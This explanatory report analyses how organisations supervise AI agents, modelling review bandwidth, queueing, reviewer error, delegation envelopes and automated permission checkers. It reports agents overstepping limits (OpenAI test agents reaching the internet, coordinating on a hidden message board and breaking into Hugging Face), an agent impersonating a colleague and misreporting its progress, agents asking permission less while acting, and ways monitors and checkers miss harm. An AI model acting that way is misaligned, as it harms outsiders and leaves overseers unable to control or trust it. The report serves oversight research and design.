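Gabison and Xian also report that a language model's behaviour can vary when people repeat or reword the same request, and that irrelevant text can distract it. This makes spot checks less informative. If an employee handles ten checked orders carefully, the manager has some reason to trust the next ninety, but the supplies agent could handle the same ten perfectly and get the eleventh wrong because a supplier had reworded its page. But copies of an agent are likely to share a weakness, so finding one mistake may let the provider fix it for every customer.

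The supervision an agent needs depends on the harm it could do. Gabison and Xian contrast an agent that books a holiday with one that designs a public library, chooses the materials and orders them. The library agent needs closer supervision because its mistakes could injure people.

Sub-agents are harder to supervise because they are further from the principal. In American law, an agent can usually appoint a sub-agent only if it reasonably believes the principal consents, or in an emergency when it can't reach the principal. Kolt asks whether an AI sub-agent should report only to the agent that appointed it or also to the human principal. If an office manager's supplies agent appoints a comparison agent that reports only to the supplies agent, the manager receives the supplies agent's summary of the comparison agent's summary.

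Each new agent also adds to agency costs, so it is worth adding only if its benefits exceed its costs. Suppose the comparison agent saves the firm $60 a month on prices. Its fee is $15, checking its rankings takes $25 of the office manager's time, and the bad rankings she misses cost $30. The firm would be $10 a month better off without it. Gabison and Xian confine their discussion to systems of up to a few dozen agents, so they say little about how these costs would grow in larger systems.

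### The firm's costs and everyone else's

The supplies agent's mistakes can cause losses for outsiders as well as for the firm. For example, a supplier may have to restock goods the agent ordered by mistake, and another customer may find those goods sold out.

Suppose the firm's American office can check every order the agent places or check one in ten. The monthly figures are invented:

| | Check every order | Check one in ten |
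|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking | $400 | $40 |
| The firm's remaining losses | $50 | $300 |
| Total for the firm | $450 | $340 |
| Losses to outsiders | $20 | $200 |
| Total for everyone | $470 | $540 |

The firm prefers to check one order in ten. Checking the rest would cost it another $360 and save it only $250. But it would also save outsiders $180, so the firm and the outsiders together would be $70 better off if it checked every order. Even an honest, well-run firm may check less than it should.

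More generally, let q be the share of orders the firm checks, C(q) the cost of checking, L(q) the firm's remaining losses and E(q) the losses to outsiders. The firm chooses q to minimise

C(q) + L(q)

while the best choice for everyone together minimises

C(q) + L(q) + E(q)

If more checking reduces E, a firm that ignores E will tend to check too little.

Delegation creates one problem between the agent and its principal and another between the principal and everyone else. An agent can fail to do what its principal wants even when nobody else could be hurt. Fixing that would not solve the second problem, because an agent that does exactly what its principal wants can still harm others.

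Greater loyalty to the firm can make things worse for outsiders. An agent that cancelled orders whenever a cheaper offer appeared might save the firm $60 a month and cost suppliers $90 in wasted handling. For this reason, Kolt objects to research that aims only to make an agent serve one user well. His example is an agent that runs an online shop profitably but treats customers unfairly on price or buys goods that badly damage the environment. The agents of competing shops might also learn to keep prices high together, which would benefit every principal.

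The outsider may have no connection with the business. Gabison and Xian describe a hypothetical case in which the owner of a chemical factory hires a security company, whose AI agent detects an intruder and summons a drone from another company. The drone crashes into a stranger's car on the way. An investigator could name all three businesses, but the car's owner had no say in how carefully they supervised their systems.

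In the matplotlib attack, the operator saved a few minutes by not reading the post, and nearly all of the harm fell on Shambaugh.

Naming the principal helps more with outsiders' losses than with the firm's, because it gives outsiders someone to claim against. But it may not change the principal's behaviour. In the example, checking every order would cost the firm an extra $110 and save outsiders $180, so the firm would switch to full checking only if it expected to pay more than about 61% of outsiders' losses ($110/$180). If a naming rule raised the expected share from 10% to 50%, outsiders would recover $100 a month instead of $20, but the firm would still check only one order in ten.

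### Problems that a naming requirement can create

A rule that every agent must have a named principal also gives operators a reason to use a stand-in, someone who lends their verified identity to an agent they don't run. The register then lists a person who didn't write the mandate and may be unable to switch the agent off. If investigators stop at that person, the real operator is safer than without the rule. The stand-in also faces a hidden-information problem, since someone paid $50 a month for the use of their name is unlikely to know what the agent will do.

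The black market in verified people that He and colleagues predict for AI agents would supply such stand-ins. They say the practice is well established among human users.

A firm can also technically comply with the rule by setting up a company with almost no assets and registering the agent in that company's name. Suppose outsiders' average loss of $200 a month comes from one $5,000 accident every 25 months, and the company has $100 in the bank. Outsiders would recover 2% of their loss, far below the 61% that would persuade the firm to check every order. This too is a prediction, and it depends on courts refusing to make the parent firm pay. A register could discourage this tactic by requiring proof of insurance.

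Kolt predicts that rich developers might avoid building specialised agents if the law held such agents to a higher standard than general ones, leaving the work to poorer companies with less reliable products. Following the philosopher Matthew Oliver, Kolt also warns that if a principal's liability depended on how much control it exercised, operators could reduce their liability by exercising less.

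Finally, a principal may treat a valid credential as a reason to stop checking. If the comparison agent presented one, the office manager might stop reviewing the tenth of the orders that she had been checking. She would save $40 a month, but if the firm's losses rose from $300 to $400, the firm would be $60 worse off.

Over-trust in agent credentials is also only a prediction, but accountable people have failed to check an AI system's output in at least one documented case. In *Mata v. Avianca*, which Gabison and Xian analyse, two lawyers gave a US court legal precedents that ChatGPT had invented. Both lawyers were identifiable and had a professional duty to be accurate, but they failed to check the precedents. The judge discovered the problem, and in 2023 the court punished them and their firm. ChatGPT had no credential for them to over-trust, so the case is only indirect evidence about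 credentials. It is better evidence that making people identifiable doesn't ensure they check an AI system's output.

### The case for ordinary supervision

The journalist Timothy Lee is much more optimistic. In *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, published in Understanding AI, he argues that people have always delegated to others who might pursue their own goals, and that the methods they use to limit the damage will mostly work on AI agents. He was responding to a 2024 paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, which warned that competition might force organisations to cut back on human checks.

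Lee's experience partly supports the warning. While he was testing Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it kept asking for permission to run commands. He often didn't understand what a command was for, and the requests became annoying, so he gave blanket permission for many common commands.

Lee concluded that approving every step is a poor method and that others, such as least privilege, are better. Least privilege means giving a worker access only to what the job requires. Claude Code could reach only the files in its working directory. Some other coding agents run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps them away from everything else. Lee thinks least privilege works better on AI agents than on people. An employee does many jobs in a week and needs access for all of them, but a company can create a new copy of an agent for each task and delete it if the result is bad.

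Another method is to review work before it takes effect. Software companies run automatic tests, ask an experienced developer to read the changes, and may release new code to 1% of users before everyone gets it. They also keep earlier versions so they can undo a mistake. Lee points out that companies similarly review written proposals for new factories and medical studies before carrying them out. If a factory takes years to build, a month spent reviewing the plans adds little to the total time.

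These methods avoid some of Kolt's objections. A locked directory restricts the agent regardless of the agent's goals, and a reviewer can reject a bad result without knowing whether incompetence or disloyalty caused it. These methods can also improve on both options in the monthly example. Suppose the supplies agent could only fill a basket, and the office manager approved one basket a week. If the reviews cost $80 a month and the remaining losses were $60 for the firm and $30 for outsiders, the total would be $170, compared with $470 for checking every order separately.

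A reader of Lee's article objected that a virtual machine contains an agent only if the agent can't break out, and that human approval is useful only if the agent can't talk people into approving bad plans. Lee's answer rests partly on his doubt that superintelligent systems will arrive. But an agent wouldn't need to be superintelligent to find a flaw in a virtual machine, so a company that uses the most capable models shouldn't assume that a virtual machine will contain them.

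Lee wrote before the incidents of 2026, two of which suggest where his argument applies. The matplotlib case partly supports him. Holding MJ Rathbun's posts for approval would have taken little effort, and Lee never claimed that everyone would supervise their agents properly. But he expects organisations to be careful largely because a bad decision can bring financial, professional and legal consequences, and the anonymous hobbyist in this case faced almost none of these. Lee explains well how a willing principal can supervise an agent, but he is much less convincing on why a principal would be willing to do so.

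The tests by Shapira and colleagues show that least privilege works less well when an agent can misuse the same access it needs. Narrower permissions would have prevented some of the damage, but not necessarily the disclosure of an owner's emails to a stranger, since an email assistant can't do its job without access to email.

Lee's methods therefore suit work that an agent can finish in isolation and a person can inspect before anyone relies on it, such as code, a draft contract or a shopping list. They are less suited to an agent that talks to strangers, publishes or makes irreversible payments, because its actions take effect before any review. The supplies agent falls in between. The firm can hold the agent's orders for approval and return most of its purchases, but it can't put the comparison agent in a virtual machine, because that agent runs on another company's computers.

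## Control bandwidth and action bandwidth

An agent can often produce work faster than a person can review it for approval. When it does, the action bandwidth of an agent or group of agents (how many consequential actions it can take in a given time) exceeds the principal's control bandwidth (how many of those actions the principal can examine and stop or correct in time). If the supplies agent places 20 orders a month and the office manager has time to check 40, she can check them all. If the firm gives the same agent to ten branches, it will place 200 orders a month and she can check only a fifth of them, although the agent hasn't changed.

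The comparison depends on which actions count as consequential. A workable test is whether undoing the action would require somebody to spend money or effort. Placing an order would count, but reading a supplier's page usually wouldn't. A principal that counted every click would find any agent impossible to supervise, but counting only payments would miss an email that gives away the firm's bank details.

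### Four parts of control

To control an action, the office manager has to see it, understand what it will do, have the power to stop it, and use that power before the effect is irreversible. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, similarly divides oversight into observation, knowledge, control and timely intervention. In the systems they observed, the companies that build agents mostly offered ways to intervene and neglected observation and knowledge. Passi and Singh think this is partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to design than a usable account of what the agent has done.

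The order for cartridges that don't fit the printer could escape the office manager at any of the four points:

| Part of control | What the office manager needs | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | A record of the order somewhere she looks | The product's summary lists only orders above £500 |
| Understanding | Enough detail to notice that the cartridges don't fit | The record gives a product code and no printer model |
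| Power | A way to cancel | The wholesaler takes cancellations only by phone, from a director |
| Time | A chance to cancel before the loss is final | She reads the record after the return period has ended |

Because a failure at any point lets the harm through, the shares multiply. Let s be the share of harmful actions she sees, u the share of those she recognises as harmful, p the share of those she has the power to stop, and t the share of those she reaches in time. Then

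share of harmful actions stopped = s × u × p × t

If each of the four were 80%, which sounds respectable, she would stop only 41% of the harmful actions.

An organisation has less power to stop an action when other organisations' agents are involved. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for Australia's industry department, describes three kinds of setting. In the first, one organisation governs and can reach every agent. In the second, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. The small firm can revoke its supplies agent's mandate in a minute, but if the comparison agent keeps ranking a bad listing first, the firm can only complain to the company that runs it.

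Those who can see evidence of an error also often fail to understand it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In the paper's opening example, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner a question over a company's chat service. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

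Errors also tended to enter long before their effects were visible. The typical error arose 18% of the way through a run, and the visible symptom typically came after a further 67% of the run, so someone who waited for a symptom would have had little time left. These figures describe agents failing to notice each other's mistakes, and a human reader might have done better. Wang and colleagues had an AI model annotate the records, and they studied only failures, so their figures can't show how often agents fail.

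### A model of random review

Suppose the firm grows and runs twenty agents that order goods, answer customers and issue refunds. Each agent takes 30 consequential actions an hour, which makes 600 in total. One reviewer who spends two minutes on each action can examine 30 an hour, or 5%. If one action in a thousand is harmful, and she recognises 80% of the harmful ones she sees, then random review stops

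0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04

or 4% of the harmful actions.

More generally, let N agents each take a actions an hour, let R reviewers each examine c actions an hour, and let u again be the share of harmful actions they recognise. As long as the reviewers can't examine everything,

share stopped = (R × c) / (N × a) × u

The table applies this to a 40-hour week:

| Agents | Reviewers | Share of actions examined | Harmful actions | Stopped | Not stopped |
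|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 5% | 24 | 1 | 23 |
| 40 | 1 | 2.5% | 48 | 1 | 47 |
| 20 | 2 | 10% | 24 | 2 | 22 |
| 20 | 20 | 100% | 24 | 19 | 5 |

When the firm doubles the number of agents, the reviewer still stops about one harmful action a week, because she examines 1,200 actions either way and about one in a thousand is harmful. Nearly all of the additional harm gets through. To examine everything, the firm would need one reviewer for each agent. That would usually defeat the purpose of having agents, since monitoring is one of the agency costs the firm wants to keep down.

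The most important assumption in this model is that attention doesn't decline with load, so the reviewer is as alert for her 240th action of the day as for her first. The model also assumes that:

- she chooses actions at random;
- every review takes two minutes;
- she can stop any harmful action she recognises, because each action she selects waits for her decision;
- she can recognise harm by looking at one action at a time.

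The model assumes that actions are chosen for review at random, so it underestimates a reviewer who can tell risky actions from routine ones. Its other assumptions mostly make it too optimistic. For example, a reviewer who checks purchases one at a time would miss sub-agents that each stay within their own limit but together exceed the firm's.

Attention matters because working faster, the obvious way to raise control bandwidth, can make a reviewer miss more of the harmful actions she examines. If she spent one minute on each action instead of two, she would examine 10% of them instead of 5%. But if haste cut her recognition rate from 80% to 30%, she would stop only 3% of the harmful actions, down from 4%.

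There are good reasons to expect some decline in human oversight. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people who face repeated permission requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. They connect it to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as the irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared to step in when it matters most. Theirs is a position paper, and they describe the evidence that this applies to AI agents as still emerging. Much of the older research concerns other kinds of automation.

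### When review falls behind

The model lets every unexamined action go ahead. A cautious firm might instead require the reviewer to examine every action in order, which creates a queue. Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures that can arise when agents interact.

The agents take 600 actions an hour and the reviewer checks 30, so the queue grows by 570 an hour. She would need another 19 hours of work to reach an action taken one hour after the start. If the agents waited for her approval, all twenty together would complete 30 actions an hour, as many as one agent could alone. If they didn't wait, she would be reviewing actions taken days earlier.

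Delays build up even when the reviewer can keep pace on average, because actions arrive in bursts and some take longer to judge than others. Queueing theory has a standard formula for the simplest case, with one reviewer, random arrivals and exponentially distributed review times (many short ones and a few long ones). If a is now the total number of actions arriving each hour and c the number she can review, the average time between an action's arrival and her decision is

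W = 1 / (c − a) hours

If a reviewer can handle 30 actions an hour, the average time from an action's arrival to a decision is 4 minutes when 15 arrive each hour, 20 minutes when 27 arrive and an hour when 29 arrive. A firm that hires just enough reviewers for its average load should therefore expect to fall behind.

An hour's delay in review does no harm if the wholesaler doesn't ship the toner until the next morning, but it makes the review useless for a blog post or a payment that can't be recalled.

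### Neglect or a change of strategy

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some evidence of how people supervise agents in ordinary use. Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with its models through its coding agent, Claude Code, and through the service other companies use to build their own agents. Users of Claude Code can replace its default permission requests with full auto-approval.

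People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of them. By about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. On its own, this looks like the decline that Mitchell and colleagues warn about, with users trusting the agent more and checking it less. But experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops.)

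Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy. New users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This interpretation is plausible for software, where a programmer can run the code to see whether it works. The change would also be a sensible response to limited control bandwidth, since a person who approves hundreds of harmless steps has less attention left for the few that matter.

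The figures don't rule out neglect, however. Users may interrupt for reasons other than preventing harm. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, but 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. The rates are also per turn, not per action. If an experienced user's turns contained twice as many actions as a beginner's, the experienced user's 9% rate would mean fewer interruptions per action than the beginner's 5%. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that some may turn on auto-approval because the default setting doesn't suit them.

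Choosing between the two readings would require knowing what share of the agent's serious mistakes each group caught, which approval and interruption rates don't measure. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the more favourable reading, and it uses these findings to argue that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action. The model of random review supports that conclusion whichever reading is right, at least for anyone who runs many agents, but it doesn't support the idea that experienced users are supervising well.

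A further problem is that people were less involved in the work that was hardest to follow, according to Anthropic's data from other companies' agents. People were involved in some way in 87% of the agents' tool calls (requests to run code, send a message and so on) on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the AI model that classified the calls sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

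Encouragingly, only 0.8% of the agents' actions appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, about five of the 600 actions the model's twenty agents take each hour would be irreversible, and one reviewer could examine all five if something reliably picked them out for her. But nearly half of the tool calls came from software engineering, where programmers can usually restore an earlier version. The irreversible share could be much higher for agents that pay suppliers or write to customers.

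### What reviewers miss

The model's 80% recognition rate is an assumption, and one experiment suggests that it may be too high. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python programming to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had an obvious defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent defect, meaning that the code passed the checks but broke one of the task's requirements. The researchers told participants beforehand that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

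Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond what the task demanded, so laziness doesn't explain most of the misses. But much of that checking couldn't have revealed the defect. In one task, which involved adding up a customer's charges, the agent's code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work would not necessarily expose the error, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Participants produced evidence that could expose the defect in 35 cases. In five of those, they looked at the evidence but didn't realise what it meant, which in terms of the four parts of control is seeing the action without understanding it.

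Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants also spent longer on tasks where they caught the defect, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although these times include getting the agent to write the code.

An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly in between. Only six people were in the second group, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive. If the pattern is real, someone supervising an agent that gets 999 actions in a thousand right may be unlikely to catch the one it gets wrong.

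With a recognition rate of 39%, the reviewer in the model would stop about 2% of harmful actions. This substitution is rough, because reviewing a refund may be easier than finding a fault in code, and the success rate varied from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Participants also had less at stake than a firm spending its own money, and some said they put in less effort for that reason. But they had more reason to be suspicious than somebody whose agents almost always get things right, since two-thirds of the agent's solutions were defective and participants saw their results after the first three tasks.

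Passi and Singh found similar problems in a computational biology laboratory whose staff test how well agents perform ordinary research tasks. In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the laboratory's tolerance and would have been accepted by anyone who checked only the answer.

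The researchers discovered the shortcut by reviewing the agent's steps, which takes time. Passi and Singh cite another study in which five agents worked together on a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. A person would need about half an hour to read them, compared with the two minutes allowed in the model.

A well-chosen picture can be much quicker to check. In another of the laboratory's tasks, the agent had to identify when each of a fly's legs was on the ground. The lead researcher checked the result with a simple graph of the left and right legs. A walking fly alternates them, so an analysis that showed anything else had to be wrong. But the graph could still look right if the agent had shifted every label by one video frame, which is an easy mistake when moving data between two programming languages that start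 counting from different numbers.

This fieldwork shows how a competent reviewer can be misled, but it can't show how often that happens. The laboratory was testing the agents rather than relying on them, so it could examine each run afterwards and lost little by finding an error late. A firm whose agents pay suppliers could lose more from a late discovery.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was an identifiable principal with expert staff, monitoring tools and full control of the computers its agents ran on, but it didn't stop them in time.

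The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's August technical report. The detail about 17 July comes from Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents in training reached the internet without permission and left messages for each other | An internal team noticed both |
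| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about agents taking a cybersecurity test | Responders traced the activity to the test and found the agents' improvised message board, but on-call staff decided that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity brought down an internal service | Responders found that agents had taken control of the service and shut it down, but the leaders in charge of incident response didn't grasp the importance of the message board |
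| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed | OpenAI had put new restrictions in place |
| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again, and from 11 July broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI didn't know about the break-in |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | OpenAI contacted it on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An internal tool raised another alert | OpenAI began to investigate |
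| 20 July | OpenAI attributed the attack to its own agents | It told Hugging Face and began to contain them |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly | |

The attack was attributed almost by accident. Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details that OpenAI had found in its investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. The agents had used other people's accounts, so an identity check at Hugging Face would probably have pointed to the wrong people.

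OpenAI also gave outside investigators access to about 1,300 agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Forlini reports that the investigators found that about 1,200 agents had sent some 70,000 messages on the board between 7 and 13 July, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. When one agent found a way to get data out of Hugging Face, hundreds of others were using it within hours.

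OpenAI could have afforded to have people read all 70,000 messages sent that week. That is about 417 messages an hour, so at two minutes each, 14 people on duty around the clock would have been enough. It could also have learned a great deal by reading far fewer. Once 700 of the 1,200 agents had joined in, a reviewer who opened the records of five agents at random would have had about a 99% chance of picking at least one participant.

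Random review is therefore much better at revealing a widespread problem than at stopping individual harmful actions. In the model, harmful actions are rare and unconnected, so catching one prevents only that one. But if the agents are copying each other, finding one harmful action can justify shutting down all of them.

OpenAI's failures came at different points in the four parts of control. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, its staff saw what the agents were doing and could have stopped the test, but they didn't understand how serious it was. On 5 July they did act, but against the compromised service, and the tests were running again two days later. They saw nothing during the attack, and by the time another alert came on 19 July, agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. More staff would have helped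 OpenAI notice the attack in July, but might not have changed the decision in June.

This case may not generalise far. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its products use so that it could measure the models' full capabilities, and most of the activity came from a research model that it never intended to release. The evidence for the earlier warnings also comes only from OpenAI's own report, because it had asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Yet OpenAI has little reason to invent warnings that it failed to act on, and it concedes that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response".

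Knowing the principal did matter afterwards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. They could not have done this before anyone knew whose agents were responsible.

According to CyberScoop, OpenAI now plans to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and to pause the work automatically if nobody resolves it. Twenty agents working at the model's pace would take 300 actions in that time. The automatic pause may be the more valuable change, because on 27 June the alert reached the right people and they let the test continue.

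## Ways to keep control in step with action

OpenAI plans an automatic pause that would stop its agents when people can't keep up with them. A principal can also choose more carefully which actions a person reviews, or limit the damage any one action can do. The firm whose twenty agents take 600 actions an hour could try all three. Its one reviewer checks 30 of those actions at random and recognises 80% of the harmful ones she sees, so she stops only 4% of all harmful actions.

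### Slower agents and better selection

The firm could cap its agents at a combined 30 actions an hour. The reviewer could then examine every action and stop 80% of the harmful ones, but the firm would give up 95% of the work. Total harm would fall by more than 80%, because agents that do less also make fewer mistakes.

Alternatively, the firm could use a filter, a program that picks out the actions most likely to be harmful. If the 30 actions it selects each hour include 90% of the harmful ones, the reviewer stops

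0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72

or 72% of them, and the agents still do all of their work.

The result is much worse if the filter makes the same mistakes as the agents, which is likely when both run on the same model. Suppose an agent orders the wrong cartridges because it missed an exception that appears only in a picture. A filter that also misses the picture will rate the order as safe. If m is the share of harmful actions that come from such shared mistakes, and the filter never selects those, then

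share stopped = (1 − m) × 0.90 × 0.80

If half of the harmful actions come from shared mistakes, the share of harmful actions that is stopped falls to 36%. If more than about 94% come from shared mistakes, the filter does worse than random review because it steers the reviewer away from nearly all of the harm.

| Arrangement | Actions a week | Harmful | Stopped | Not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
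| Random review | 24,000 | 24 | 1 | 23 |
| Cap of 30 an hour | 1,200 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Filter that finds 90% | 24,000 | 24 | 17 | 7 |
| Same filter, with half of the harm from shared mistakes | 24,000 | 24 | 9 | 15 |

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind framework (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), warns that agents that are too similar are more likely to fail at the same time. A firm could use a filter from a different company, though models from different companies can still share weaknesses. It could also choose some actions for review at random. If the reviewer chose five of her 30 actions this way, she would catch a harmful action that the filter can't detect about once every three months. That is slow, but one catch might be enough for the firm to correct the filter.

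Even with the better filter, only about one in 56 of the actions the reviewer sees would be harmful. She would still spend most of her day approving harmless actions, so her attention could decline.

### Delegation envelopes

An agent can also reduce the reviewer's work by recognising when it should ask. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) uses the term "delegation envelope" for the set of actions that an agent may take without asking. The agent acts within the envelope, asks at its boundary, and must refer anything outside it to somebody with authority or abstain.

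The envelope is usually smaller than the mandate. The supplies agent's mandate might cover orders up to £500, while its envelope lets it act alone only on repeat orders below £100.

For an action to fall inside the envelope, four conditions must hold: the agent has understood the task, it relies on acceptable evidence, it uses a permitted method, and it has the authority. Since an agent often can't be certain of all four, Armesto and Kolb also define a version based on probability. The agent may act alone if

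P(all four conditions hold) ≥ α(R)

where R is the severity of the action and α is a threshold that never falls as severity rises.

A simple comparison of costs explains why riskier actions need greater confidence. Suppose asking takes $4 of the office manager's time and she always gives the right answer. If the agent is right with probability p, and a mistake would cost L dollars, acting alone is cheaper on average when

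(1 − p) × L < 4

The agent needs to be more than 80% sure before placing an order that would cost $20 to return. It needs to be 99% sure if a mistake would cost $400, and 99.9% sure if it would cost $4,000.

Armesto and Kolb give the example of an agent that rebooks a business trip after a meeting moves. If the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than $200, the agent may place a temporary hold on a fare and draft a message to the traveller on its own. It must ask about an increase close to the limit, and it needs approval to buy a ticket or change an international trip.

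The envelope also has to cover sequences of actions. A company may let somebody draft a payment or approve one, but not both. Similarly, the supplies agent shouldn't be able to avoid the £100 limit by splitting a £180 order in two.

Armesto and Kolb's paper is conceptual and reports no tests, and both authors are executives at a software company that builds related systems. The harder problem is where the probability comes from, because current models tend to be overconfident even when wrong, as Tomašev and colleagues note. An agent that is 99.9% sure of everything will never ask, however carefully the firm sets its thresholds.

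### Whether agents ask when they should

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests how well models choose between acting and asking. Each of its 156 short scenarios contains an instruction, some background and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Most scenarios form 48 matched pairs, designed to differ in a single feature: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether the action is reversible, or whether other people will see the result. In one pair, a user asks an agent to clean up a folder, and the agent proposes moving a file to the Trash in one scenario and deleting it permanently in the other.

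Ten models from five families, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, judged every scenario five times. The models' answers matched the majority view of three computer-science students between 51% and 73% of the time. For comparison, each student agreed with the other two in 74% to 80% of cases where those two agreed with each other.

A high score was weak evidence of good judgement. After seeing the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a crude keyword rule that scored 69%, higher than eight of the ten models. Yet the rule's decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. The highest-scoring model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, acted just as often when the stakes were high as when they were low.

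The models responded most strongly to whether the user had requested the action, choosing to act 78 to 100 percentage points less often when the user hadn't. They chose to act 17 to 63 points less often when the action was irreversible. Whether other people would see the result had almost no effect, which is a concern for agents that publish things, as MJ Rathbun did.

Pochampally then turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks that the models had to carry out with simulated tools. Every model stopped to ask for permission less often during these tasks than it had chosen to when judging the same scenarios. The rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and from 40% to 6.7% for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

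The test can't isolate the cause of the drop because the two settings differed in several ways. In the tool version, for example, the models had to work out the action themselves, and nothing mentioned permission. But the tool version is closer to how a firm would use an agent, so a vendor's score for judging proposed actions may overstate how often its agent will check with the user.

Explicit rules worked much better. When a written policy settled what to do, the three models that Pochampally tested were between 97% and 100% accurate. A firm should therefore tell its agent to get approval before buying anything that can't be returned, instead of relying on the agent's assessment of risk. A written rule helps only in situations that somebody foresaw.

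These results come from invented scenarios and only three student judges. In 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes or reversibility, something else also changed. Some evidence suggests that agents do ask in ordinary use. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But only 11% of its stops were to get approval, and the data can't show whether it stopped at the right moments.

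### Automated permission checks

An agent that often asks for permission can tire out the person who answers. Anthropic's response is auto mode, in which another AI model decides most of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic announced it as a preview in March (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and made it the default for new sessions on most subscription plans in August.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a checker that judges whether an agent's action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. Low-risk actions, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project, go ahead without this check. A quick check errs towards blocking, and a slower one reconsiders whatever the quick check flags. The checker sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue it into a bad decision. After a block,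 the agent looks for a safer approach. If the checker keeps blocking the agent, a person takes over.

In Anthropic's tests, the checker blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. With only 52 real actions tested, the true rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. A request to "clean up" some work, for example, doesn't necessarily authorise the agent to overwrite the work's history.

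If the same rates held for the firm's twenty agents, the checker would wrongly block two or three actions an hour and let through about four of the 24 harmful actions each week. The reviewer could look at every blocked action in about six minutes an hour. But the rates come from programming and might be quite different for refunds or purchases.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode's checker with 1,053 paid testers. The researchers replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

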